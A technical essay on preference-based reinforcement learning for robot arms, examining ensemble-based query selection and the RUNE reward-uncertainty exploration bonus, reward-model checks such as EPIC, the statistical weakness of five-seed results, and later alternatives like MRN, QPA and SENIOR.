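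Suppose three models give one pair the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another pair 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for both, so a rule based on the entropy of the average cannot distinguish them. But the first pair may be a tie, in which case the answer would reveal little. For the second pair, the entropy of the average is 0.693 nats and the average of the three entropies is 0.448 nats. The difference, which is 0.245 nats for the second pair and zero for the first, is the mutual information between the answer and which model is right, if each is equally likely to be right.

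Despite this difference, entropy and disagreement sampling outperformed the other rules on the four-legged robot in *B-Pref*. Coverage sampling was no better than uniform sampling and took longer. With the teacher that declares ties, the two uncertainty-based rules produced more ties than the others but still led to higher returns.

The benefit of choosing uncertain pairs depends on the task. In the PEBBLE experiments, it made no difference on simpler walking and running tasks and little difference on easy robot-arm tasks, such as closing a drawer, but it generally helped on harder tasks. Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling made performance worse on some tasks. Uniform sampling is therefore a necessary baseline for any more elaborate rule.

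### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Christiano and colleagues trained each member of their ensemble on a different sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. PEBBLE uses an ensemble of three networks. Liang and colleagues also use three in RUNE. They train every network on the same comparisons, but each starts from different random weights and gets the data in different random batches. The usual measure of reward uncertainty is the standard deviation of the members' predictions for a state and action. Some methods add it to the reward to encourage exploration, and others subtract it to encourage caution.

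The spread of the ensemble's predictions measures how much the fitted reward depends on the starting weights and the order or selection of the data. The members should agree where many comparisons constrain the prediction, but elsewhere each extrapolates in its own way. Three members give only a rough measurement of the spread. If predictions were normally distributed, the standard deviation across three members would typically vary by about half its average value from one ensemble to another, compared with about a quarter for ten members.

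Some of the spread may have nothing to do with what the teacher wants. Add a constant c to the reward for every step. Over a segment of H steps, each sum grows by Hc, so

P′ = exp(R₁ + Hc) / (exp(R₁ + Hc) + exp(R₀ + Hc)) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₀)) = P

because the factor exp(Hc) cancels. Suppose one model gives 0.2 to every step of a ten-step clip and 0.1 to every step of another, for sums of 2 and 1. A second model gives 0.7 and 0.6, for sums of 7 and 6. They disagree by 0.5 at every step, yet both predict the same choice with probability 0.73. No number of comparisons between segments of equal length can remove this disagreement.

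Scale causes a similar problem. Doubling every reward changes the sums from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 and raises P from 0.73 to 0.88, so the answers contain information about scale only through how consistently the teacher chooses. If the teacher never errs, larger differences always fit better, and the rewards keep growing unless something limits them. Two members whose rewards differ only by a factor of two agree on the best policy, but the spread between them is largest where the reward is furthest from zero.

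PEBBLE and RUNE keep every reward prediction between −1 and 1 by passing it through tanh. Liang and colleagues do this because many reward functions fit the same answers. The bound limits constant shifts but doesn't eliminate them, so predictions ranging from −0.4 to 0.6 can still all move up by almost 0.4 or down by almost 0.6. The bound can also hide disagreement between networks, because tanh turns outputs of 3 and 5 into 0.995 and 0.9999.

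Christiano and colleagues avoid much of this by rescaling each member's rewards separately before averaging them. Engineers can do the same before measuring the spread, using the same fixed set of steps for every member. They can also measure disagreement in P, as disagreement sampling does, because adding a constant to a member's rewards doesn't change P.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested whether constant shifts explain the spread in scores from reward models for language models. They trained ten output layers, or heads, on about 50,000 comparisons of written answers. In each of four test categories, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. They then subtracted each head's score for the rejected answer, which removes any constant. The differences still varied substantially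 across heads, so the heads did not differ by constants alone. Differences in scale could also cause this variation without changing which answer each head prefers.

That ensemble also shows how members can collapse to identical predictions. All ten heads were linear functions of the same 2,048 features from a frozen network, so the cross-entropy loss was convex. Heads trained to completion on the same data would therefore make the same predictions, unless the data left something undetermined. Banerjee and colleagues trained the heads for half a pass through the data, and some of the spread in predictions may come from the random starting weights. Further training could have reduced that spread without any new comparisons.

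Liang and colleagues expect the spread to approach zero as answers accumulate, which is good if the models have become accurate. But models trained on the same data also share its errors. If every preferred clip shows the gripper touching the handle, all three models may learn to reward touching the handle instead of opening the door. They would then agree because the questions left a gap, and a program that chooses questions by disagreement would have no basis for choosing one that fills it.

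### Checking the fitted model

The simplest check is to test the model on answers left out of its training data. Christiano and colleagues held out 1/e of the data (about 37 per cent) for each ensemble member. They adjusted the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A model that always predicts a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. If the teacher errs at random 10 per cent of the time, even a perfect model predicts only 90 per cent of answers correctly and has a loss of 0.325.

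The held-out comparisons should come from the arm's latest behaviour, because the model's accuracy on old clips is weak evidence of its accuracy in places the arm has only just reached. Engineers can test the model on each new batch of answers before training on it. They should also check calibration. When the model gives a segment a probability of about 0.73 of being preferred, the teacher should choose that segment about 73 per cent of the time.

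A separate test shows whether disagreement predicts error. Engineers could sort 200 new comparisons by how much the members' values of P vary. If the average prediction were wrong on 10 of the 100 with the least disagreement and 30 of the 100 with the most, disagreement would appear to predict error. But close pairs are harder to predict and also tend to produce more variation in P, so engineers should compare error rates among pairs with similar average predictions. Banerjee and colleagues' measurements of the ten heads show how large the spread was, but not whether it was largest where the scores were wrong.

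If the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, engineers can compare it with the learned one directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance for this, EPIC, which ignores differences that cannot change the best policy. It first removes any potential-based shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s):

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

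The expectation is over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently from chosen distributions. If shaping raises the reward through Φ(s′), the first term in the expectation falls by the same amount. The second term cancels the effect of Φ(s), and the third removes constants. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

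The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using the wrong reward is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times this distance, where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K grows if the sample underrepresents transitions that the best policies make. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is at least 1,600 times ‖R‖, so the bound is too loose to predict the regret in a real task. It still guarantees that the regret approaches zero as the distance does, provided the sample covers those transitions.

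An experiment in a simple maze shows how much the sample matters. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | True return after training on it |
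|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. On the random or expert sample alone, Mirage looks better than the reward fitted to comparisons, even though a policy trained on Mirage performed very badly. Neither the random nor the expert policy visited the remote spot often enough for Mirage's error to show up in the samples.

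EPIC has other limits. It draws states independently, so it can evaluate a reward model on impossible moves, such as the gripper jumping from one side of the door to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that learned models give inaccurate values for transitions outside their training data. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is "sound", a technical requirement that Gleave and colleagues' bound does not satisfy. EPIC can also be zero for two models that predict different choices, because shaping changes the total rewards of clips that start or end in different states.

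For a real door, the true reward is unavailable, so engineers can only measure distances between learned models. Gleave and colleagues suggest that agreement is more convincing when the models come from different methods or data. An ensemble trained on one set of answers lacks this variety. The sample should include transitions from the policy trained on the learned reward, as well as from random and expert behaviour, because training will push that policy toward any transitions where the model overestimates the reward.

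## Using reward uncertainty as an exploration bonus

According to *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reward models are reliable on familiar behaviour but less reliable on behaviour unlike the examples they were trained to compare. RUNE, a method by Liang and colleagues, gives the robot arm a bonus for behaviour on which its reward models disagree. This draws the arm towards unfamiliar behaviour, so that the program has clips of it to show the teacher.

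### The reward and the training loop

Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the three models' predictions for a state and action, each kept between −1 and 1 by tanh. RUNE trains the arm on

r_total = mean(r₁, r₂, r₃) + β_t × std(r₁, r₂, r₃)

β_t = β₀ (1 − ρ)^t

where std is the standard deviation, β₀ is the starting weight of the bonus, ρ is its decay rate and t is the training step. Liang and colleagues set β₀ to 0.05 and try values of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 for ρ.

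Suppose the gripper is on the door handle, and the three models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for pressing down. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.216, so with the starting weight of 0.05, the total is 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.216 = 0.411. If all three models predict 0.41 for resting on the handle, resting gets no bonus and its total is 0.410. The arm therefore learns to press, even though pressing has a slightly lower mean predicted reward. Once the teacher has compared some clips of pressing with clips of resting, the models' predictions for pressing should be closer together, and the bonus should shrink whichever action the teacher preferred.

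The rest of the loop comes from PEBBLE. After 9,000 steps of practice without a reward, there is a feedback session every 10,000 steps. On the door tasks, each session has 50 questions about 50-step segments, so 5,000 answers take 100 sessions and about a million steps. The questions are chosen by disagreement sampling. RUNE changes only where the arm goes, and it needs no new networks because PEBBLE already trains three reward models.

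After each session, the program recalculates the mean and standard deviation for every step in memory. Otherwise, an old step could keep earning a bonus for a disagreement that the teacher has since settled. The models stay fixed between sessions, so the stored values remain valid. The program stores the two numbers separately and multiplies the standard deviation by β_t only when it draws the step for training, so old steps also get the current weight.

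### Bonuses for novelty and for surprise

Most exploration bonuses do not depend on the teacher. The simplest reward the agent for visiting rare states. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a program can count its visits to a state and give a bonus of 1/√n on the n-th visit, but in a large world it will see most states at most once. In *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead base the bonus on the distance to the k-th nearest stored state, much as PEBBLE does during practice. For camera images, they first pass each image through a network with fixed random weights. On a version of the half-cheetah task with sparse rewards, this bonus raised the average return to about 600, while two standard methods without it failed.

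Other bonuses reward surprise. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced ICM, in which a network predicts what will follow an action and the agent's bonus is the prediction error. This error stays high when outcomes are random. Suppose a curtain beside the door flaps and is equally likely to be at +1 or −1 at the next step. The best single prediction is 0, which is wrong by 1 every time, so an agent that watches the curtain gets a bonus forever. Burda and colleagues call this the noisy-TV problem. Their method avoids it by having a network predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. That output depends only on what the agent currently sees, so in principle the error can fall to zero.

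In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) avoid the problem differently, by training five networks to predict the next state and using the variance of their predictions as the bonus. With enough data, all five predict 0 for the curtain, so the variance vanishes even though every prediction is still wrong.

RUNE applies this idea to predictions of reward. If the teacher does not care about the curtain, and the comparisons include enough clips of it to show this, the three reward models learn to ignore it. A novelty bonus would encourage the arm to visit an empty corner of the room until it had been there often enough, whereas RUNE gives no bonus for the corner if the models all predict no reward there. RUNE can also give a bonus for states that the arm has visited thousands of times. Ten thousand visits to the handle will exhaust a novelty bonus, but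 the models' predictions can still differ, because the visits alone provide no information about whether the teacher wants the handle turned gently or briskly.

The same property is a weakness when the reward models agree about part of the room only because they share an error. RUNE's bonus there is close to zero, so the arm has no more incentive to explore that area than it had under PEBBLE. A novelty bonus would still encourage the arm to go there.

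### How much the bonus can change

The standard deviation of three numbers between −1 and 1 is largest when two are at one end of the range and the third is at the other, which gives √(8/9), or 0.943. The bonus therefore cannot exceed 0.05 × 0.943 = 0.047 per step. (Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by two instead of three, which raises the limit to 0.058.) Predicted rewards cover a range of 2, so at a single step the bonus can change which of two actions ranks higher only if their mean predicted rewards differ by less than about 2.4 per cent of that range.

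The bonus can add up over many steps. Suppose one route to the door passes through 100 steps on which the standard deviation is 0.2, and another passes only through states on which the models agree. The unfamiliar route receives a bonus of 0.01 per step, which adds up to 0.63 with the discount factor of 0.99 that Liang and colleagues use. The familiar route would need an extra 0.01 of predicted reward at every step to compensate.

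Even so, two other influences on the arm's behaviour are often larger than the bonus. The first is SAC's reward for random actions, which has a weight that starts at 0.1. At that weight, halving the spread of one of the arm's four action numbers lowers that reward by about 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069 per step, which is more than RUNE's largest possible bonus. The second is error in the mean predicted reward. If the three models' predictions for an unfamiliar state typically have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of about 0.3/√3 = 0.17, around ten times the bonus of about 0.015. The bonus does consistently favour states where the models disagree, while the errors can favour any state. But the gap is wide enough that anyone who sees an improvement with RUNE should check that the bonus caused it, for example by shuffling the bonuses among the stored steps and training again.

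Constant shifts between the models, which comparisons cannot remove, weaken the bonus further. Suppose these shifts alone give a standard deviation of 0.3 everywhere, and the models' predictions for the handle also differ for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined standard deviation at the handle is √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.316. This is 0.016 higher than elsewhere, whereas without the shifts it would be 0.1 higher. At the starting weight, the extra bonus for going to the handle therefore falls from 0.005 to 0.0008.

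### How long it lasts

The bonus fades because the models' predictions converge as answers accumulate and because its weight, β_t, decays on a fixed schedule taken from Seo and colleagues. Their bonus also shrinks as memory fills with similar states, but they found that decaying the weight made performance more stable. The table shows how much of the starting weight remains if t counts the arm's steps.

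| Decay rate ρ | Steps to halve the weight | Left after 10,000 steps | Left after 100,000 steps | Left after a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 690 | 0.005% | none | none |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 | 37% | 0.005% | none |
| 0.00001 | 69,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

Feedback sessions are 10,000 steps apart, so at ρ = 0.001 the bonus disappears within one interval, before the teacher can judge much of the behaviour it produced. At ρ = 0.0001, the bonus loses nearly two thirds of its weight between sessions and is gone after ten of the hundred sessions. Only the slowest rate maintains the bonus for a large part of the questioning. Seo and colleagues used slower schedules, with rates of 0, 0.00001 and 0.000025, and also tried a starting weight of 0.25.

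The schedule is essential once the program stops asking the teacher questions, which happened earlier in training when Liang and colleagues tested smaller budgets of answers. After the last session the reward models no longer change, so any remaining disagreement between them is permanent. With a constant weight, the arm would keep collecting a bonus for visiting states that the program will never ask the teacher about.

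### Results on robot-arm tasks

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. They ran each configuration with five random seeds.

They compared RUNE with three other bonuses, adding each to PEBBLE in turn. The StateEnt bonus is the distance to the k-th nearest stored state, the Disagree bonus is the variance of five predictions of the next state, and the ICM bonus is the error of a single prediction. They plotted success against training steps for closing a door (1,000 answers), opening a door (5,000) and opening a drawer (10,000). All three existing bonuses helped PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped most on each task. RUNE also achieved higher returns than the other bonuses on a harder task, picking up an object and placing it somewhere else.

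They then compared final success rates with and without RUNE, at two budgets of answers per task. Six tasks used PEBBLE. The seventh, pressing a button, used PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. The numbers after the ± signs are the standard deviations across runs reported by Liang and colleagues. The last two columns give the gain from RUNE and its estimated standard error, calculated from those figures.

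| Task | Answers | Without RUNE | With RUNE | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
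| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
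| Button Press (PrefPPO) | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Button Press (PrefPPO) | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

RUNE has the higher average in 12 of the 14 rows and ties in the other two, where both methods always succeed. The most direct evidence of its feedback efficiency is that, on every task, RUNE with the smaller budget did at least as well as PEBBLE with the larger one. On Sweep Into, in which the arm pushes a puck into a hole, RUNE reached 0.90 with 5,000 answers and PEBBLE reached 0.80 with 10,000. At four seconds per answer, giving 5,000 fewer answers would save a person about five and a half hours.

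Liang and colleagues kept three reward models in the ensemble because ensembles of three, five and seven learned about equally fast on Door Open. When they cut the questions per session from 50 to 10 on Window Close, PEBBLE's final success rate dropped sharply, while RUNE's stayed high. The EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one was also smaller and settled sooner with RUNE on Door Open, and they report similar measurements for two other tasks.

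The EPIC result is the only direct evidence that RUNE improves the reward model itself, but it uses transitions from a random policy. Such transitions did not reveal the error in Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward, and a robot arm moving at random seldom opens a door. We therefore learn little from the result about the part of the task where the reward matters most. Repeating the measurement on transitions from the trained policies would be a much better test.

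### What five runs can establish

Several comparisons in the table depend on a single run. On Sweep Into with 10,000 answers, PEBBLE's success rate over five runs has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40. If exact, these figures mean that four runs succeeded completely and one failed completely, because 0.40 is the largest standard deviation possible at that mean. RUNE failed in none of its five runs. If the two methods were equally good and exactly one of the ten runs failed, it would be one of PEBBLE's half the time. The result for Door Close with 500 answers follows the same pattern.

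A standard deviation describes how much the runs differ from one another, but judging their average requires its standard error. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for n runs with standard deviation σ as the mean plus or minus 1.96 σ/√n. The entries of 0.40 show that Liang and colleagues divided the sum of squared deviations by five. Dividing by four, as is usual when estimating from a sample, would have given 0.45. With this correction, the standard error of a five-run average is half the printed standard deviation.

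For Door Unlock with 5,000 answers, the standard errors are 0.21 without RUNE and 0.20 with it. RUNE's gain is 0.14, with a standard error of √(0.21² + 0.20²) = 0.29. The 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 0.43 to a gain of 0.71, so this row alone doesn't show which method is better. No other row is conclusive either. The largest gain relative to its standard error, for Window Close with 1,000 answers, is 1.5 standard errors.

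Results with a standard deviation of zero are also less certain than they look. A method that succeeds 55 per cent of the time will still succeed in all five runs about one time in 20. And one entry can't be right as printed, at least if each run contributes a single success rate. It gives a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.08, but because no rate can exceed 1, five rates with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.05.

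Five runs were normal for the field, though researchers had already shown that so few could be misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm on the half-cheetah, all with identical settings, into two groups of five. The two groups' learning curves were significantly different on a standard test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found substantial uncertainty in median scores on a benchmark of games even with 50 runs.

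*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate the number of runs needed in advance. Liang and colleagues would have needed about 170 runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.14 on Door Unlock, with runs as variable as these. That agrees with *Position* (2024), which estimates that ranking algorithms reliably can take hundreds to thousands of runs per task.

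The rows together are stronger evidence than any single row. The average gain over all 14 is 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.04 if the rows are independent. RUNE was ahead at one or both budgets on all seven tasks and behind on none. If RUNE had no effect and each task was equally likely to favour either method, the chance of this would be 1 in 128.

### Unequal tuning

That calculation doesn't account for unequal tuning. Liang and colleagues tuned the decay rate of every exploration method and reported the best results, while PEBBLE kept its original settings.

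Choosing the best of several settings raises the score even if the method does nothing. Suppose RUNE has no effect, so the five-run averages for its three decay rates and for PEBBLE differ only by chance. Each of the four averages is equally likely to be the highest, so the best RUNE setting beats PEBBLE three times in four. If Liang and colleagues picked the decay rate separately for each task, using the same runs they reported, RUNE's chance of beating PEBBLE on all seven tasks is 0.75⁷, or 13 per cent, which is too high to rule out luck. Fresh runs at the chosen settings would remove the problem, and so would choosing the best of three settings for PEBBLE too.

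The comparison with other bonuses has a different fault. Every method used the same starting weight of 0.05, but their bonuses are in different units. RUNE's bonus is a standard deviation that cannot exceed 0.94. StateEnt and ICM use a distance between states, and Disagree uses a variance, which has squared units. If the state gives positions in metres and five models' predictions of the gripper's position typically differ by a centimetre, the variance is 0.0001 and the weighted bonus is 0.000005. If positions were in centimetres, the same disagreement would give a weighted bonus of 0.05. One starting weight cannot suit all of these bonuses, and changing the decay rate does not correct a bonus that starts out ten thousand times too small.

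Later work confirms that scale matters this much. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) rebuilt eight exploration bonuses in one library and varied their details one at a time. Agents failed to explore with almost all the bonuses unless these were rescaled in some way. On a large version of a grid world in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door, their implementation of ICM solved 60 per cent of episodes, compared with none in earlier work. RUNE's tanh fixes its scale from the start, which may explain part of its lead over the other bonuses.

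With a teacher who makes no mistakes, adding an exploration bonus to PEBBLE probably helps on robot-arm tasks, since all four bonuses tested did. RUNE adds the least overhead of the four and showed no sign of harm on any of the seven tasks. The results do not establish that disagreement about reward guides exploration better than novelty does, or how large the gain is on any particular task. They also do not show what happens when the teacher is a person.

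Some of these doubts could be settled without hundreds of runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends paired comparisons, which reduce variability, and experiments that test whether a method solves its intended problem. For RUNE, such experiments would check whether the arm visits states of high disagreement, whether the program's queries then include them, and whether the models' predictions improve there.

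### Signs of a badly set bonus

Engineers who use RUNE should record the mean reward and the weighted bonus separately for each batch of training data, along with the success rate or the teacher's judgment of recent clips. The recommendations below are based on how the method works and on experience with other bonuses, but nobody has tested them as a set on RUNE.

- If the arm visits the same places as it does with the bonus switched off, the bonus is too weak. The useful comparison is between differences in the bonus and differences in the mean reward for the actions available in one state. Before raising β₀, engineers should remove constant shifts from the models' predictions.

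- If the weight has vanished while the models still disagree and questions remain, ρ is too large. It is easier to choose a half-life in feedback sessions and work backwards. For a half-life of ten sessions at 10,000 steps each, ρ should be 0.693/100,000, or about 0.000007.

- If predicted reward and success stop rising while the arm keeps returning to states with a high bonus, the bonus is too strong or lasts too long. Engineers can lower β₀, and they should finish training with the bonus at zero, since the arm will eventually have to work without it.

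- If disagreement about some behaviour stays high after several sessions, the program may not be asking about it. Disagreement sampling looks at the models' predicted choices, while the bonus looks at their predicted rewards, so a state can earn a large bonus without ever appearing in a question. The remedy is to reserve some questions for the segments with the highest bonus. If the teacher has already answered such questions, the remaining disagreement is probably a difference in scale, and rescaling each model's predictions should remove it.

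- If success jumps up and down after each session, the cause may be the sudden change in every stored bonus. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) describes the same difficulty with dynamics models, whose disagreement keeps changing as they learn. A lower β₀ or smaller, more frequent sessions would soften the jumps.

Burda and colleagues keep a drifting bonus on a steady scale by dividing it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the returns it produces. This helps when one β₀ has to work for several tasks. With RUNE, however, the rescaling partly cancels the bonus's natural decline as the models' predictions converge, so the decline depends more on the decay schedule.

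Another option is to train separate networks to estimate future reward and future bonuses, then add their estimates. RUNE already stores the two quantities separately, so the change is small, and changing β_t would no longer force the networks to relearn their estimates. The evidence is mixed. Yuan and colleagues found that separate estimates clearly outperformed adding the bonus directly to the reward when the agent had to find the goal of a single maze. Burda and colleagues expected the same benefit on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but found none when both kinds of return ended with the episode, as they would for an arm that starts each attempt afresh.

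## How the bonus has held up and what has replaced it

RUNE, Liang and colleagues' method, rewards the arm for going where three reward models disagree and is now a common baseline. Most of the later evidence about it therefore comes from researchers who were testing their own methods and had little reason to make RUNE perform as well as it could.

### RUNE as other researchers ran it

The most useful of these comparisons is in *SENIOR* by Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), who added RUNE's bonus to both PEBBLE and *Meta-Reward-Net* (MRN). Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022) designed MRN for small budgets of answers.

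An ordinary reward model only has to predict the teacher's choices. MRN also trains it to give rewards from which the Q-function, the network that estimates future return, can predict those choices. Every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, the program copies the Q-function and updates the copy once with the current rewards. It then predicts the teacher's choice from the copy's estimates at the first step of each segment:

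P = exp(Q(s₁, a₁)) / (exp(Q(s₁, a₁)) + exp(Q(s₀, a₀)))

Here (s₁, a₁) and (s₀, a₀) are the opening steps of the two segments. Finally, the program changes the reward model in the direction that would have made these predictions fit the teacher's answers better. MRN clearly outperformed PEBBLE when answers were scarce, but their performance converged as the budget rose from 100 to 2,000 answers on a walking task and on Door Open. One weakness is that Q estimates everything that follows the opening step, but the teacher saw only the segment.

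The table gives success rates after a million steps, averaged over five runs with a scripted teacher.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE's bonus | MRN | MRN with RUNE's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 250 | 82 | 54 | 60 | 76 |
| Window Close | 250 | 60 | 80 | 66 | 80 |
| Handle Press | 250 | 42 | 58 | 62 | 76 |
| Window Open | 250 | 20 | 60 | 44 | 78 |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 38 | 42 |
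| Door Unlock | 1,000 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 66 |
| Average | | 53 | 60 | 54 | 70 |

With MRN, the bonus helped on all six tasks, by 16 points on average. With PEBBLE, its effect ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 40, and the average gain of 7 has a standard error of about 10. The MRN columns are the cleaner test because the PEBBLE columns also differ in how the program chose its questions, which was by entropy in the runs without the bonus and by disagreement in the runs that had it.

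Even the MRN result is less certain than it seems. Ni and colleagues list the same three decay rates for RUNE that Liang and colleagues tried. If they kept the best rate for each task, and their runs varied as much as those on Door Unlock in the original paper, that choice alone would have added about 17 points, as much as the whole gain.

Ni and colleagues also plotted where the gripper went on Door Lock during the first 200,000 steps. With RUNE, its positions were not particularly concentrated around the lock. They explain that RUNE explores wherever the reward is uncertain, whether or not the place is relevant to the task.

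RUNE does no better in tests under harder conditions. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024), it scored 202 on a simulated running task, while SURF, which makes more use of each answer by cropping clips and labelling further pairs itself, scored 260. With sparse networks whose connections change during training, RUNE's score about doubled to 411, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice between RUNE and SURF.

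In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated teachers whose mistakes depend on the clips they compare. One type errs more when two clips are alike. Another gives wrong answers on the pairs the reward model is least certain about. This second type should be especially hard for RUNE, because its bonus and its questions both favor cases where its reward models disagree. Methods that do not filter the answers often did better than RIME, which filters them on the assumption that mistakes are spread evenly. This is evidence against RIME's filter, but it does not show that RUNE's bonus works well with such teachers.

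### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

A bonus can bring the arm to new behaviour, but the program still has to query the teacher about it. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that the queries are often about other behaviour. In the simplest test, a point had to cross a square to a goal, and the teacher answered only eight questions. Whether the program picked segments at random or by disagreement, most of them lay away from the paths that the current policy was taking. The answers might improve the reward model overall, but they were of little use for the next policy update. On walking and running tasks, too, PEBBLE selected clips of actions that the current policy would rarely have taken.

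The proposed remedy, QPA, needs about 20 lines of code. The standard PEBBLE software draws its questions from the latest 100 episodes. QPA picks segments at random from only the latest 10 for most tasks, and from the latest 30 or 60 for robot arms. It draws half of each training batch from the same recent episodes. It also cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each pair of segments the teacher compares, and reuses the teacher's answer for all of them. Since QPA doesn't measure disagreement, it needs only one reward model.

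Hu and colleagues justify the focus on recent behaviour with a bound. If the learned reward is wrong by ε on average along the current policy's path, and the Q-function adds an error of α, then

average error in estimated return ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step contributes at most 1. The bound doesn't include errors elsewhere. Those errors matter when the agent has to decide whether a quite different policy would be better, but the bound doesn't cover that comparison.

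QPA's gains over PEBBLE were large for walking and running. With 100 answers, PEBBLE scored 389 on a two-legged walker and QPA scored 803, while SAC trained on the true reward scored 949. The gains were small on robot-arm tasks, from 74 to 80 per cent on Door Unlock, 58 to 65 on Drawer Open and 80 to 84 on Door Open. Individual runs varied by up to 43 points, so these three results don't show that QPA is better. When Ni and colleagues ran QPA on their six arm tasks, it averaged 53 per cent, the same as PEBBLE, and on Window Close it scored 26 against PEBBLE's 60.

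Hu and colleagues also ran two experiments on exploration. Performance declined when they took 20 or 50 per cent of the questions from the whole memory, in the hope of finding rewarding states there, and when they removed SAC's reward for random actions. So random actions helped the agent, but asking about a wider range of episodes did not. RUNE's bonus should therefore work best when the questions come from the episodes it has just influenced, though Hu and colleagues did not test that combination.

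### Returning to places the teacher liked

SENIOR replaces disagreement with a bonus for places that are both preferred and unfamiliar. The program estimates two densities over positions of the gripper, f_P from the teacher's comparisons and f_E from the arm's own recent experience, and takes their ratio:

g(p) = f_P(p) / f_E(p)

It then rescales g so that the bonus runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the densities are 2 and 0.5 at the lock, 0.2 and 0.2 in a corner, and 1 and 4 at the arm's usual starting position. The ratios are 4, 1 and 0.25, so the bonuses are 1, 0.2 and 0. The arm heads for the lock until its visits have raised f_E there to about the level of the first density. The weight on the bonus starts at 0.1 and decays on a schedule like RUNE's. The weighted bonus is therefore at most 0.1 per step, about twice RUNE's maximum.

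The bonus depends only on position, so it is the same for a gentle turn of the handle as for a brisk one. It also draws the arm back to regions that already appear in the comparisons, and would do little to reveal a better way of doing the task elsewhere.

SENIOR also changes the questions. It favours segments in which the gripper moves a lot, and then pairs whose main directions of movement differ, because people find these easier to compare. It finds the direction by principal component analysis, which identifies the line of movement but not which way the gripper travelled along it. Unless the software fixes the sign separately, it can treat two movements in the same direction as opposite.

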